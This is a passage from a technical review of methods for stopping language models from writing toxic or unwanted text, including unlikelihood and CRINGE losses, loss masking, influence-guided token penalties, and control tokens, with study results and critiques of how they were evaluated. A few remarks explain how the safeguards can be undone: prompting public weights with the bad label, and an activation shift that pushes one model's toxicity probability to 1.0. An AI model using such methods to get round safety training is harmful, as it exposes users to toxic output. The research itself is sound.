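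Before this training, the model assigned higher probability to contradictory replies (perplexity 12.5) than to unrelated ones (36.7), probably because a contradiction reuses many words from the sentence it contradicts. When an unrelated reply was paired with a contradictory one, the model assigned the unrelated reply the higher probability only 18 percent of the time before training and 78 percent after. In longer conversations the improvement was smaller, from 36.8 to 69.8 percent. Training raised perplexity on contradictions to 248.9, but raised perplexity on ordinary dialogue only from 11.4 to 11.9.

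These figures come from scoring replies that people had already written, so they don't measure how often the model would contradict itself when writing its own.

### Harmless words in bad sentences

If the loss penalises the whole sentence "You are such an idiot", it also lowers the probabilities of "You", "are", "such" and "an". It may even push these words down harder than the insult, because the push on a token is equal to its probability and common words are easier to predict. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.3 after "You", and "idiot" a probability of 0.05 after "You are such an", then the push on "are" is six times as strong.

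Ordinary training on harmless text pushes these words back up. Simple counting shows how the two balance out. Suppose harmless passages contain some opening *n* times and follow it with a particular word *k* times. Suppose bad passages follow the same opening with the same word *m* times. A model flexible enough to fit each opening separately would minimise

$$-k\log p - (n-k)\log(1-p) - \alpha m\log(1-p)$$

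and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{k}{n + \alpha m}$$

Deleting the bad passages gives *k/n* instead, and training on them unmarked gives *(k + m)/(n + m)*. The table applies these formulas to invented counts, with α = 1.

| Word and opening | Harmless passages | Bad passages | Unmarked | Deleted | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" after "You are such an" | 10 of 1,000 | 500 of 500 | 34% | 1% | 0.7% |
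| "an" after "You are such" | 1,000 of 5,000 | 500 of 500 | 27% | 20% | 18% |
| A harmless word after a dialect phrase | 20 of 100 | 500 of 500 | 87% | 20% | 3% |

When harmless text is plentiful, the penalty barely harms common words, but it also achieves little more than deletion does. The serious damage is in the last row, where a classifier has wrongly labelled most uses of a dialect phrase as bad. The word should have a probability of 87 percent, but deletion lowers it to 20 percent and the penalty lowers it to 3 percent.

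The penalty's advantage over deletion is clearest after openings that never appear in harmless text, such as the first half of a tirade. Deletion gives the model no information about what to write next there, so it has to extrapolate from similar openings. The penalty at least lowers the probability of the words that followed in the bad text.

*Don't Say That!* gives an example of harmless training text keeping a model from learning to avoid ordinary words. When a speaker had said they did not like running, unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of the reply "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9. When the speaker had said they liked running, the perplexity of the same reply fell from 26.2 to 3.1. The model had learned to avoid the sentence when it contradicted what the speaker had said. This worked because the training data had many good replies about the same subjects as the bad ones,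 which a collection of toxic web text does not come with.

### Offering an alternative

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, tried to control where the freed probability goes. For each bad token *c*, their method draws an alternative *a* from the other tokens that the model currently ranks highest. It then penalises the bad token only in comparison with that alternative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{p_c}{p_a}\right)$$

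The CRINGE loss pushes the bad token down by $p_c/(p_c + p_a)$ and the alternative up by the same amount. The size of the push depends on the bad token's probability relative to the alternative's, not on its overall probability. If both have a probability of 0.01, the unlikelihood loss pushes the bad token down by only 0.01, while the CRINGE loss pushes it down by 0.5. The CRINGE penalty becomes small only when the bad token is much less probable than the alternative.

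However, the alternative may be no better. In the three-token example, the method would pick "imbecile" three times out of four. The average pushes would be −0.71 for "idiot", +0.50 for "imbecile" and +0.21 for "optimist", which is only slightly better than before. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives.

"The CRINGE Loss: Learning What Language Not to Model" describes fine-tuning BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 400 million parameters, on safe and unsafe text and then giving it toxic messages to answer. A classifier judged 59.4 percent of the original model's replies safe. The share rose to 86.7 percent with the unlikelihood loss and 94.5 percent with the CRINGE loss. In a further round, the model wrote new replies, the classifier labelled them, and training continued on the enlarged dataset, which raised the share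 to 99.9 percent.

Only CRINGE got an extra round, so the fair comparison is after a single round, when unlikelihood training scored 86.7 percent and CRINGE scored 94.5 percent. CRINGE's later score of 99.9 percent is also inflated because the same classifier labelled the new replies and graded the result, although a separate test with Perspective API also favoured CRINGE. Two other methods that learn from good and bad examples scored 94.7 and 95.2 percent, about the same as CRINGE after one round.

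The gap was smaller on other tasks. For avoiding contradictions, the unlikelihood loss scored 92.3 percent and single-round CRINGE 95.3 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the original model. In open conversation, with users' ratings as the labels, the two methods scored almost the same. The unlikelihood loss therefore seems to be a reasonable method that could be improved, and it produced large gains despite its tendency to promote the next-worst word.

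The three published replies suggest how the CRINGE model stayed safe. Each begins with a version of "I'm sorry", and in one the model then asks whether the user has any pets. In ordinary conversation, its replies still matched human ones slightly better than the original model's did, so it had not become evasive everywhere.

### Reading bad text without predicting it

Loss masking is gentler. The model reads the bad tokens as context, but its predictions of them don't count toward the loss. In the counting example, masking gives the marked word the same probability as deletion does, *k/n*. Unlike deletion, masking still trains the model on the harmless text that follows the bad words. Recognising an insult, for example, helps the model predict the reply.

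Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested both masking and the unlikelihood loss under the name SLUNG. They took OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text from its training data, and reran the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining. They mixed in about 212 million tokens of Reddit threads that had failed the original toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence, and the score determined how the sentence was treated in training.

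| Model | Sentences rated not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | absent | absent | absent |
| Low-risk baseline | trained on | absent | absent |
| Toxic baseline | trained on | trained on | trained on |
| SLUNG with masking | trained on | masked | masked |
| SLUNG with unlikelihood | trained on | trained on | penalised |

They penalised only the definitely toxic sentences because penalising the doubtful ones as well made the model slightly worse. They attribute this to non-toxic sentences wrongly flagged as toxic, since penalising these does more harm than ignoring them.

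Wang and colleagues measured toxic generation with 2,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts. To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The toxic baseline generated by far the most toxic text. Both SLUNG models generated much less, and they recognised toxicity better than even the toxic baseline. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the toxic sentences must have helped. The same pattern held after further training on instructions and answers.

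The original OLMo, which was not trained on the added Reddit text, wrote the least toxic text of all. SLUNG therefore improves recognition of toxic text with little increase in the toxicity of what the model writes, but it doesn't make that writing cleaner than training on filtered text does. The models were also trained on the toxic text only at the end of pretraining, so we don't know how masking would work from the start.

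The penalty made the models worse at predicting some harmless text. On non-toxic Reddit posts that the models had not seen, perplexity was 17.91 with the unlikelihood loss, 17.14 with masking and 17.19 for the low-risk baseline. On text from OLMo's usual training mixture, the methods were practically equal. One would expect this pattern if a penalty mainly harms the prediction of ordinary words in the kinds of text where bad passages are common.

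In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn facts about people without learning to write their names. They fine-tuned OLMo on short texts about invented authors and marked only the name tokens.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masking | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

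The untrained model often used names because it copied them from the questions. With masking, it learned to write "she" or "he" instead, even though it was never penalized for using names. It still trained on the answers that began with other words, and these were enough to change its behavior. But with both methods, the model also lost some of the facts. Names are much easier to mark exactly than toxicity.

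A model can still learn from masked text, which can be a benefit or a drawback. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted their models to know as little medicine as possible, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They point out that masking keeps the context coherent but might let a model form useful representations of the masked words. Their alternative replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. A model of 1.8 billion parameters trained this way did only as well on medical text as one trained on unfiltered text with about one 7,000th of the computation. When whole medical documents were deleted instead, the fraction was about one 30th. Placeholders therefore suit knowledge that a model should lack, while masking suits insults better, because a model should be able to recognise them.

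### Choosing the tokens by their effect

All of these methods depend on someone deciding which tokens are bad, and a toxicity classifier may not pick the tokens that actually teach a model to be toxic. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, estimate each training token's effect directly. They use influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if a piece of training data counted slightly more. The score of token $x_j$ is

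$$S_j = (\bar{g}_{\text{toxic}} - \bar{g}_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Here $\bar{g}_{\text{toxic}}$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes a set of toxic completions more probable, and $\bar{g}_{\text{safe}}$ is the same for a set of harmless completions. The last factor is the direction that makes the training token more probable, and $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss. A token scores high if learning to predict it also makes toxic completions more probable relative to harmless ones.

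The method ranks documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high the scores are. It then works down the list, marking each high-scoring token and its immediate neighbours, until it has marked 2 percent of the training data. Training lowers the log-probability of the marked tokens, weighted by λ, and raises that of all the others. Because this is gradient ascent rather than the unlikelihood loss, the gradient on a marked token doesn't shrink as the token becomes less likely.

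Coalson and colleagues trained four models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, going over it four times. The table gives results for one of them, Pythia-1B. Toxicity probability is again based on 25 continuations per prompt. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a story passage.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
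| Deleting text with banned words | 0.448 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Deleting text that Detoxify flags | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| Fine-tuning on better and worse answers | 0.433 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| Steering each word with a second model | 0.138 | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide wrote far less toxic text than either filtered model, but its perplexity was almost a fifth higher than with ordinary training. The increase varied by model, from 25.84 to 26.77 in the smallest and from 17.83 to 23.01 in one based on Llama 3.2. Coalson and colleagues suspect that their training set was too small for the larger models. When they used the method to fine-tune pretrained models instead, toxicity probability fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 and perplexity rose by at most 0.5 percent. A penalty this strong may therefore work better in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

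The reduction in toxicity probably looks larger than it is. Detoxify was used both to select the toxic completions that guided the method and to score the trained models, and the prompts for both steps came from the same collection. When measured with a classifier built to detect implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes, IF-Guide reduced toxicity probability from 0.563 to 0.230, and filtering reduced it to 0.410. IF-Guide still did better than filtering, but by a much smaller margin than when Detoxify scored the models.

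One of their tests varied λ in a 410-million-parameter model while keeping the marked tokens the same, to separate the effect of penalising tokens from the effect of choosing them well.

- At λ = 0, which amounts to loss masking, toxicity probability was 0.26. Filtering with Detoxify gave 0.33.
- At λ = 1, it was 0.09, and perplexity rose from 20.8 to 21.9.
- Above λ = 1, training broke down. The models repeated tokens endlessly, and toxicity probability exceeded 0.80.

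The penalty therefore did more than masking alone, with a modest drawback. The breakdown is a known danger of gradient ascent. In the counting example, the gradient ascent loss has no minimum when λ*m* is greater than *k*, because lowering the word's probability always reduces the loss. The unlikelihood loss doesn't have this problem because it cannot fall below zero. Coalson and colleagues did not test the unlikelihood loss on the same tokens, though the comparison would have been useful.

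The results also depended heavily on which tokens were marked. Toxicity probability was 0.43 with no neighbours marked, 0.09 with one marked on each side, and 0.45 with two. Penalising a few harmless words around an insult apparently helps, but a method this sensitive to a one-word difference would need careful retuning for new data.

IF-Guide's models also kept some ability to write toxic text. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in the 1-billion-parameter model's activations that separated toxic prompts from harmless ones. Shifting the activations the opposite way raised toxicity probability to 1.0, so the model had apparently learned to suppress toxic text.

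### Penalising what a filter has removed

Developers can both delete bad text and penalise it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did both, again using medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus from ordinary pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents they had removed.

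They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. For models of about 1 billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.23 million after Rathi and Radford's placeholder method, and 2.09 million with the added penalty. The penalty barely affected the model's predictions of general text. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, so undoing the penalty's effect would still take little training.

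Glarou and Jaggi tried a version of gradient ascent that stops penalising a token once it is less probable than a random guess. Plain gradient ascent gave a better trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. A penalty that fades is safer for the rest of the model, but a persistent one may suppress the unwanted material more thoroughly, at least when ordinary training continues between the penalty steps and repairs some of the damage. The comparison used models of only 113 million parameters and did not include the unlikelihood loss.

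They also compared penalising whole documents with penalising only the medical tokens in them. The token-level penalty did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine, but it made relearning easier. Relearning took 2.4 to 2.9 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 3.05 times when the penalty covered whole documents. They suggest that errors in the token labels may explain part of the difference. The documents they penalised were the most medical in the corpus, so nearly every sentence was relevant. A toxic web page is usually more mixed, so penalising all of it would penalise many more harmless sentences.

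## Control tokens: learning text together with its label

A penalty has to be strong enough to suppress bad words without also suppressing ordinary ones. Conditional training avoids this trade-off because it doesn't penalize any text.

### The procedure

1. A classifier scores each segment of the training text. A segment may be a sentence, a few thousand tokens or a whole document.
2. The developer puts a control token in front of each segment: a good token if the score is below the threshold, and a bad token if it is above.
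3. The model trains on all of this text with the ordinary likelihood loss.
4. To generate text, the developer starts the model from the good token.
5. While the model writes, the developer sets the probability of the bad token to zero.

The last step, blocking the bad token, matters when a document contains many labels, as in the sentence-by-sentence labelling of Korbak and colleagues. A model trained on such documents can also predict the next label, so a good token at the start covers only the first sentence. If the model generated the bad label for 5 percent of later sentences, independently of each other, a ten-sentence passage would have a 37 percent chance of containing at least one sentence written under the bad label. Blocking the bad token forces the model to continue under the good one.

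### What a perfect learner would write

The training objective is the usual one with the label *c* added to the context:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x \mid c) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)$$

Bayes' rule shows which text the good label asks for:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general as conditioning a model of ordinary text on evidence about what people prefer. Here the evidence is the classifier's label. With a fixed threshold, p(good | x) is 1 for every passage the classifier accepts and 0 for every passage it flags. The formula therefore removes the flagged passages and scales up the probabilities of the rest, as filtering does.

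A perfect learner given the good label would therefore write the same kind of text as a perfect learner trained on filtered data, including the kind of bad text that the classifier missed. At the error rates in the earlier example of 100,000 sentences, about one sentence in 190 would still be bad.

The counting example gives the same result. Harmless passages continued "You are such an" with "idiot" 10 times in 1,000, and bad passages did so 500 times in 500. After the good label, "idiot" should have a probability of 1 percent, exactly as with deletion. After the bad label it should have a probability of 100 percent. If nobody supplies a label, the model has to weigh the two cases by how likely each label is after this opening:

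$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\,p(c \mid x) = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.01) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = 0.34$$

This is the 34 percent that ordinary training on unmarked text gives.

Any advantage over filtering with the same threshold must therefore come from imperfect learning or from contexts that filtering removes. Real models don't learn perfectly, so they may still learn something useful from the flagged text. Labelling sentences also preserves passages in which a civil sentence follows an insult. Filtered corpora contain few such passages, which could help a model answer a hostile prompt.

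### Labels that come with the text

The idea began as a way to control style. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. They labelled each text by its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or an individual Reddit forum, so they needed no classifier. They cut the text into stretches of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source label at the start of each, so the model never trained on unlabelled text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) counts about 50 such labels.

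The labels changed what the model wrote. Given the opening "A knife", it wrote about screaming and sobbing after the label for horror stories, but wrote a satisfied customer's comments after the label for reviews. A developer could also add a rating to the review label, and *Plug and Play Language Models* used such ratings to request positive or negative text.

But the prompt often mattered more than the label. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reports results for CTRL on prompts whose sentiment was the opposite of the one requested. When asked for positive text, CTRL wrote it 19 percent of the time after negative prompts that GPT-2 never continued positively. When asked for negative text after positive prompts, CTRL still wrote positive text 79 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for GPT-2.

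### A toxicity label added late

Gehman and colleagues applied the method to toxicity. They added a toxic and a non-toxic token to the vocabulary of the smallest GPT-2, put the matching token before each of about 150,000 random web documents, and trained the model on these documents three times over. This barely helped, and further training on non-toxic documents alone worked much better (see the opening section).

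One likely reason is that the non-toxic label was too lenient. The most toxic 2 percent of documents in the corpus had scores from about 0.5 upwards. If Gehman and colleagues used their usual threshold of 0.5, about 98 percent of the documents got the non-toxic label, and only about 3,000 got the toxic one. Text labelled non-toxic was then almost the same as ordinary web text, and many of those documents probably contained an insult. The non-toxic documents used for the other model were the cleanest 2 percent of the corpus, with an average score of 0.021. The comparison is therefore partly between a lenient and a strict definition of non-toxic text.

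The label also came late, and the new tokens meant nothing to GPT-2 until this short extra training.

### Labelling the model's own writing

Quark shows that a label can work well even when it is added after pretraining. Lu and colleagues started from a larger version of GPT-2 and repeated three steps.

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and Perspective API scores the results. All the continuations go into a growing pool.
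2. The method sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal groups, each with its own control token.
3. The model trains on continuations from all five groups, each with its token in front.

In the first round the original GPT-2 writes the continuations. In later rounds the model starts from the token for the best group, so the pool gradually fills with less toxic text. The training objective is

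$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta\bigr)\right]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the continuation and $r_k$ the token for its group. The first term is ordinary conditional training. The second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original GPT-2, $p_0$, and β sets how much this counts. It keeps the model from forgetting how to write normally.

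The table compares Quark with further training on non-toxic text and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained here with the same reward. The perplexity figures come from scoring each model's text with a larger GPT-2, so a high figure suggests odd text.

| Model | Toxicity probability, web prompts | Toxicity probability, story prompts | Perplexity of output, web prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
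| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.3 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 0.363 | 31.2 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.5 |

Quark did well on story prompts even though it had trained only on web prompts. The outputs became slightly less varied, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.85 to 0.80 on the web prompts.

Perspective API provided both the reward and the final scores, so these figures probably overstate how much Quark and PPO reduce toxicity. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs for the web prompts. They judged Quark's output less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 percent of pairs and more toxic in 7 percent. They judged it less toxic than PPO's in 12 percent of pairs and more toxic in another 12 percent, and the result was the same against further training on non-toxic text. Most outputs from every model are harmless, so comparing pairs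 may miss real differences. Still, the human ratings don't show the tenfold gap that Perspective API measured between Quark and further training on non-toxic text.

Quark's best label is much stricter than the one in the earlier GPT-2 experiment, because it marks only the top fifth of the pool and the threshold rises as the pool improves. Quark also labels the model's own mistakes, much as sequence-level unlikelihood training penalises repetitions that the model wrote. Either difference could explain much of the improvement, and Quark's model was also larger.

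### Sentences, scores and the share of text to label

Prabhumoye and colleagues introduced labels at the start of pretraining and tested two formats. MEDA puts "toxicity: 0.5" in front of toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of clean ones. INST uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post", picked at random from a few similar ones. Each 2,000-token sample counted as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more and as clean if it scored below 0.1. The rest stayed unlabelled.

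Starting from the clean label reduced toxicity probability by an average of 54 percent with scores and 61 percent with sentences, across four combinations of model size and amount of data. Prabhumoye and colleagues concluded that sentences work better, but they had labelled 90 percent of the clean samples when using sentences and only 50 percent when using scores. Their additional tests on the smaller models allow a fairer comparison.

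| Clean samples with a label, as a share of all samples | Score label, 357M parameters | Sentence label, 357M parameters | Sentence label, 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 17.3% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 31.1% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The figures are toxicity probabilities with the clean label, for models trained on 96 million samples. Ordinary training gave 0.36 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. When the shares are equal, neither form is consistently better. The smaller model benefited from more labels, while the larger one did about as well with the smallest share, which meant labelling only about 7.5 percent of the text, including the toxic samples. With more training data, however, extra labels lowered the larger model's toxicity probability from 0.18 to 0.14.

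Labelling a small share is attractive because it leaves most of the training data unchanged. Google likewise added toxicity control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining text for PaLM 2 (2023).

Labels with exact scores reduced toxicity much less than labels with two fixed values. When the label gave the classifier's score to two decimal places, toxicity probability fell by only 7 percent. With two fixed values, it fell by 36 percent according to the paper's text and by 50 percent according to its results table. Exact scores probably did worse because splitting the samples among a hundred possible labels leaves few examples of each, and because the difference between 0.07 and 0.08 carries almost no information.

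The method also worked in a model with 8.3 billion parameters, where sentence labels lowered toxicity probability from 0.35 to 0.11 and filtering lowered it to 0.28. Different thresholds may explain part of this gap. The filter kept all text that scored below 0.5, whereas the clean label marked only text that scored below 0.1, about the cleanest third of the corpus. A model that learned the labels perfectly would, when given the clean label, write like a model trained on that third alone. In the smallest model, a stricter filter narrowed the gap. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 reduced toxicity probability from 0.29 to 0.23, compared with 0.15 for sentence labels. The experiments did not include a filter at 0.1, because it would have been hard to find enough clean text to replace what it removed.

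The labels also did not clearly make the models better at recognising offensive text, which was part of the reason for using them. Over the same four configurations, scores on recognition tests rose by 1.3 percent with sentence labels and 2.5 percent with filtering. In the largest model, they rose by 12.7 percent with sentence labels and 11.5 percent with filtering.

### Making the model work without a label

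A model trained only on text with a label in front may do badly when the label is missing. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. Each training document had a domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before it as a label. The models were then tested without labels on ten sets of questions.

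| Training text | Average score without a label |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
| Labels throughout | 50.3 |
| 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled, mixed | 56.4 |
| First 90% labelled, last 10% unlabelled | 56.7 |

Labelling all the text badly hurt performance, with the score on one test of common sense falling from 64.8 to 37.2. Leaving a tenth of the text unlabelled fixed this, and putting that tenth at the end of training worked slightly better than mixing it in. Gao and colleagues call the version with unlabelled text at the end MeCo, and it matched an ordinary model trained on 50 percent more text. Making the unlabelled stage 20 percent of training gave about the same result, and 30 percent was slightly worse. They also left the label out of the loss, because training the model to predict it had slightly hurt performance in early tests.

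The labels still worked after the unlabelled stage. Starting the text with en.wikipedia.org made the model's writing several times less toxic than that of an ordinary model with no label. The address also helped the ordinary model, which had presumably seen it in web text, but it helped less.

With toxicity labels, however, a final stage on unlabelled and unfiltered text would teach the model the mix of good and bad text again. Web addresses don't raise this problem, because they are there to help the model learn and nobody minds if it writes ordinary web text without them. The models of Prabhumoye and colleagues give some idea of the result for toxicity, since most of their training text had no label. When these models ran without a label, sentence labelling lowered toxicity probability by only 5 to 13 percent, less than filtering did. A developer who wants low toxicity without a label should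 probably filter the unlabelled text.

### When labels help learning and when they hurt

The gain in learning speed depends on the kind of label. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds: full web addresses, quality scores from 0 to 5, and labels for topic and format. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with 10 percent unlabelled text mixed in throughout.

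Only web addresses helped. Quality scores and topics made no clear difference, and adding quality scores to the addresses removed the gain. When both models were tested with five worked examples before each question, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Its final average score was 47.8, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without the worked examples, the two were nearly equal at 46.9 and 46.7. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the benefit of MeCo, though they used different data, models and test software.

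A toxicity label is more like a quality score than a web address, since it is a coarse judgement by a classifier. These results give little reason to expect it to make a model more capable. Gao and colleagues found that the benefit stayed the same when they replaced each domain name with a random string, so the benefit came from knowing which documents belonged together. A toxicity label provides very little of that information, because it puts nearly every document in one group.

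Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a case in which labels do harm. They invented an artificial language in which each sentence is built from a single symbol in five steps. Each step uses one of two sets of rules, which makes 32 possible grammars. The label showed which set was used at none, one, three or all five of the steps, and half of the training sentences had no label. They then gave each model the start of a sentence without a label and tested whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

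| Choices revealed by the label | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely with short prompts. With longer prompts they recovered, and some did slightly better than the model trained without labels. When no label was given, the models were equally good on average at predicting the next token, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual training loss.

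The sum used earlier for a model without a label explains this. The model has to work out which label probably applies, p(c | x), and then what follows given that label, p(y | x, c). Training with labels makes the second part easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the first. The label is obvious only when the prompt is long. Higuchi and colleagues tried to read the label from the models' internal activations after five tokens, and did no better than chance for the models trained with detailed labels.

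The result is probably less worrying for toxicity than it looks. A toxicity label has two values, like the label that revealed one choice, and that label did almost no harm with five-token prompts. The problem also arises only when the model generates text without a label, and a conditionally trained model is normally given the good one. It would matter more if a developer trained a model with detailed labels, such as labels for several kinds and degrees of harm, and then released it to run without them.

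### Strengthening the label

A developer can also make the label count for more during generation. Fan and colleagues ran their models both with and without the label and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of logits:

$$a = a_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(a_{\text{label}} - a_{\text{none}})$$

At γ = 1 this is ordinary generation with a label, and at higher values the label has more influence. They mostly used 1.5. For 50 prompts about health, GPT-4o rated the continuations 8.0 out of 10 without a label, 8.3 with a label for health articles, and 9.1 with that label strengthened. Setting γ too high gave absurd results. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 4, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery.

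They tested this formula on topic and style, but it could also apply to toxicity. Suppose "idiot" and "optimist" are the only possible next words, and "idiot" has a probability of 34 percent without a label and 1 percent with the good label. At γ = 1.5, its probability falls to about 0.14 percent, well below its frequency in the good pile. Strengthening the label could make up for some of the bad text that the classifier missed, but it would also amplify the classifier's bias. If false alarms have already made a dialect rarer after the good label, a higher γ would make it even rarer.

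### The bad text stays in the model

The model also learns to write text that matches the bad label, however well the good label works. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who replaces the non-toxic label with the toxic one will get toxic text. Lu and colleagues also trained Quark on its most toxic continuations, marked with a separate token. In MeCo, scores on four sets of questions were 0.6 to 2.9 points lower when the prompt began with 4chan's address than when it had no label, so an undesirable source label can affect more than tone.

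The form of the label therefore affects security. If the label is a special token, a company that runs the model on its own servers can remove that token from users' input and stop the model from producing it. A sentence such as "This is a toxic post" is much harder to block, because users can reword it. Neither form offers protection once the model's parameters are public, because anyone can then prompt the model with the bad label. Even if the label is blocked, the model can still write the bad text, and a prompt that resembles the bad training text might elicit it.

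## Control tokens for gender balance in dialogue

A control token can record any property that a program can detect, including one that is neither good nor bad. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) used control tokens to control whether a dialogue model's replies mention men, women, both or neither. Gendered words are easy to count, so each token's effect is easy to see.

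### An unbalanced fantasy world

The experiments used LIGHT, a collection of about 11,000 conversations set in a medieval fantasy game. Crowdworkers invented characters such as a farmer or a witch, wrote a short self-description for each, and then played the characters in pairs.

Annotators used the descriptions to label 258 characters as male, 159 as female and 1,460 as neutral. The descriptions referred to men nearly three times as often as to women. Male words such as "king" and "he" made up 73 percent of the gendered words in the conversations, compared with 70 percent on Reddit and 50 percent in ConvAI2, a collection of small talk between crowdworkers.

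### Three remedies

- **Swapping words.** A program copied the conversations and replaced each gendered word with its counterpart, such as "grandmother" with "grandfather". This can produce bad grammar, since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", and it misses any word that isn't on the list.
- **Collecting new data.** Crowdworkers reversed the gender in existing descriptions and invented new characters. Although the instructions asked for diverse characters, they invented three times as many men as women, so Dinan and colleagues left out the new men. Crowdworkers then wrote 507 new conversations, which added about 6 percent to the data.
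- **Control tokens.** A program checked each reply for male and female words and added one of four tokens to the end of the conversation that came before it.

Eaton and Naghavi (2022), in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, repeated the experiment and describe the format. The token "f1 m0" means that the reply contains at least one female word and no male ones. An example from LIGHT looks like this in that format:

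| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| End of the conversation so far | "This is your new mother and you must respect her!" |
| Control token | f1 m0 |
| Reply to predict | "Hey lady, how are you doing." |

A reply containing the word "lady" goes in the female group. The model first learned from 2.2 billion Reddit examples without control tokens, which were added late in training.

### Tokens that match the human reply

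Dinan and colleagues trained a baseline model on the original data, one model with each remedy, and one with all three. They had each model reply to conversations it had not seen. The models with control tokens received the token that matched the human's actual reply.

The table shows two groups of conversations, one where the human reply had no gendered words (61 percent) and one where it had only female ones (8 percent). Word overlap, scored from 0 to 100, measures how closely a model's replies match the human ones over all the conversations.

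| Model | Gendered words (human used none) | Male share of these | Gendered words (human used only female) | Male share of these | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% | 88% | 2.4% | 78% | 11.4 |
| Swapped words | 0.9% | 71% | 1.2% | 56% | 11.6 |
| New data | 2.8% | 82% | 4.6% | 72% | 10.4 |
| Control tokens | 0.1% | 69% | 4.8% | 3% | 11.4 |
| All three | 0.1% | 64% | 5.8% | 7% | 12.0 |

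The baseline used male words even more heavily than its training data did. In one reply it wrote "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom." Swapping words helped, but the new data alone did little. The models with control tokens followed them closely.

A model that follows its control tokens can still produce gender-imbalanced dialogue. About 32 percent of the human replies contained a male word and 12 percent a female one, so a model that follows tokens matching those replies will reproduce the imbalance. The comparison also favours the models with tokens, because each token contains information about the reply the model is supposed to match.

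### Choosing a token without knowing the reply

In real use there is no human reply to take the token from, so the developer has to choose one. Dinan and colleagues also tested the combined model with the same token for every reply. The ranges cover all four groups of conversations.

| Token supplied | Gendered words | Male share of these | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 2.4–3.7% | 78–90% | 11.4 |
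| f0 m0 (neither) | 0.1–0.2% | 25–82% | 11.6 |
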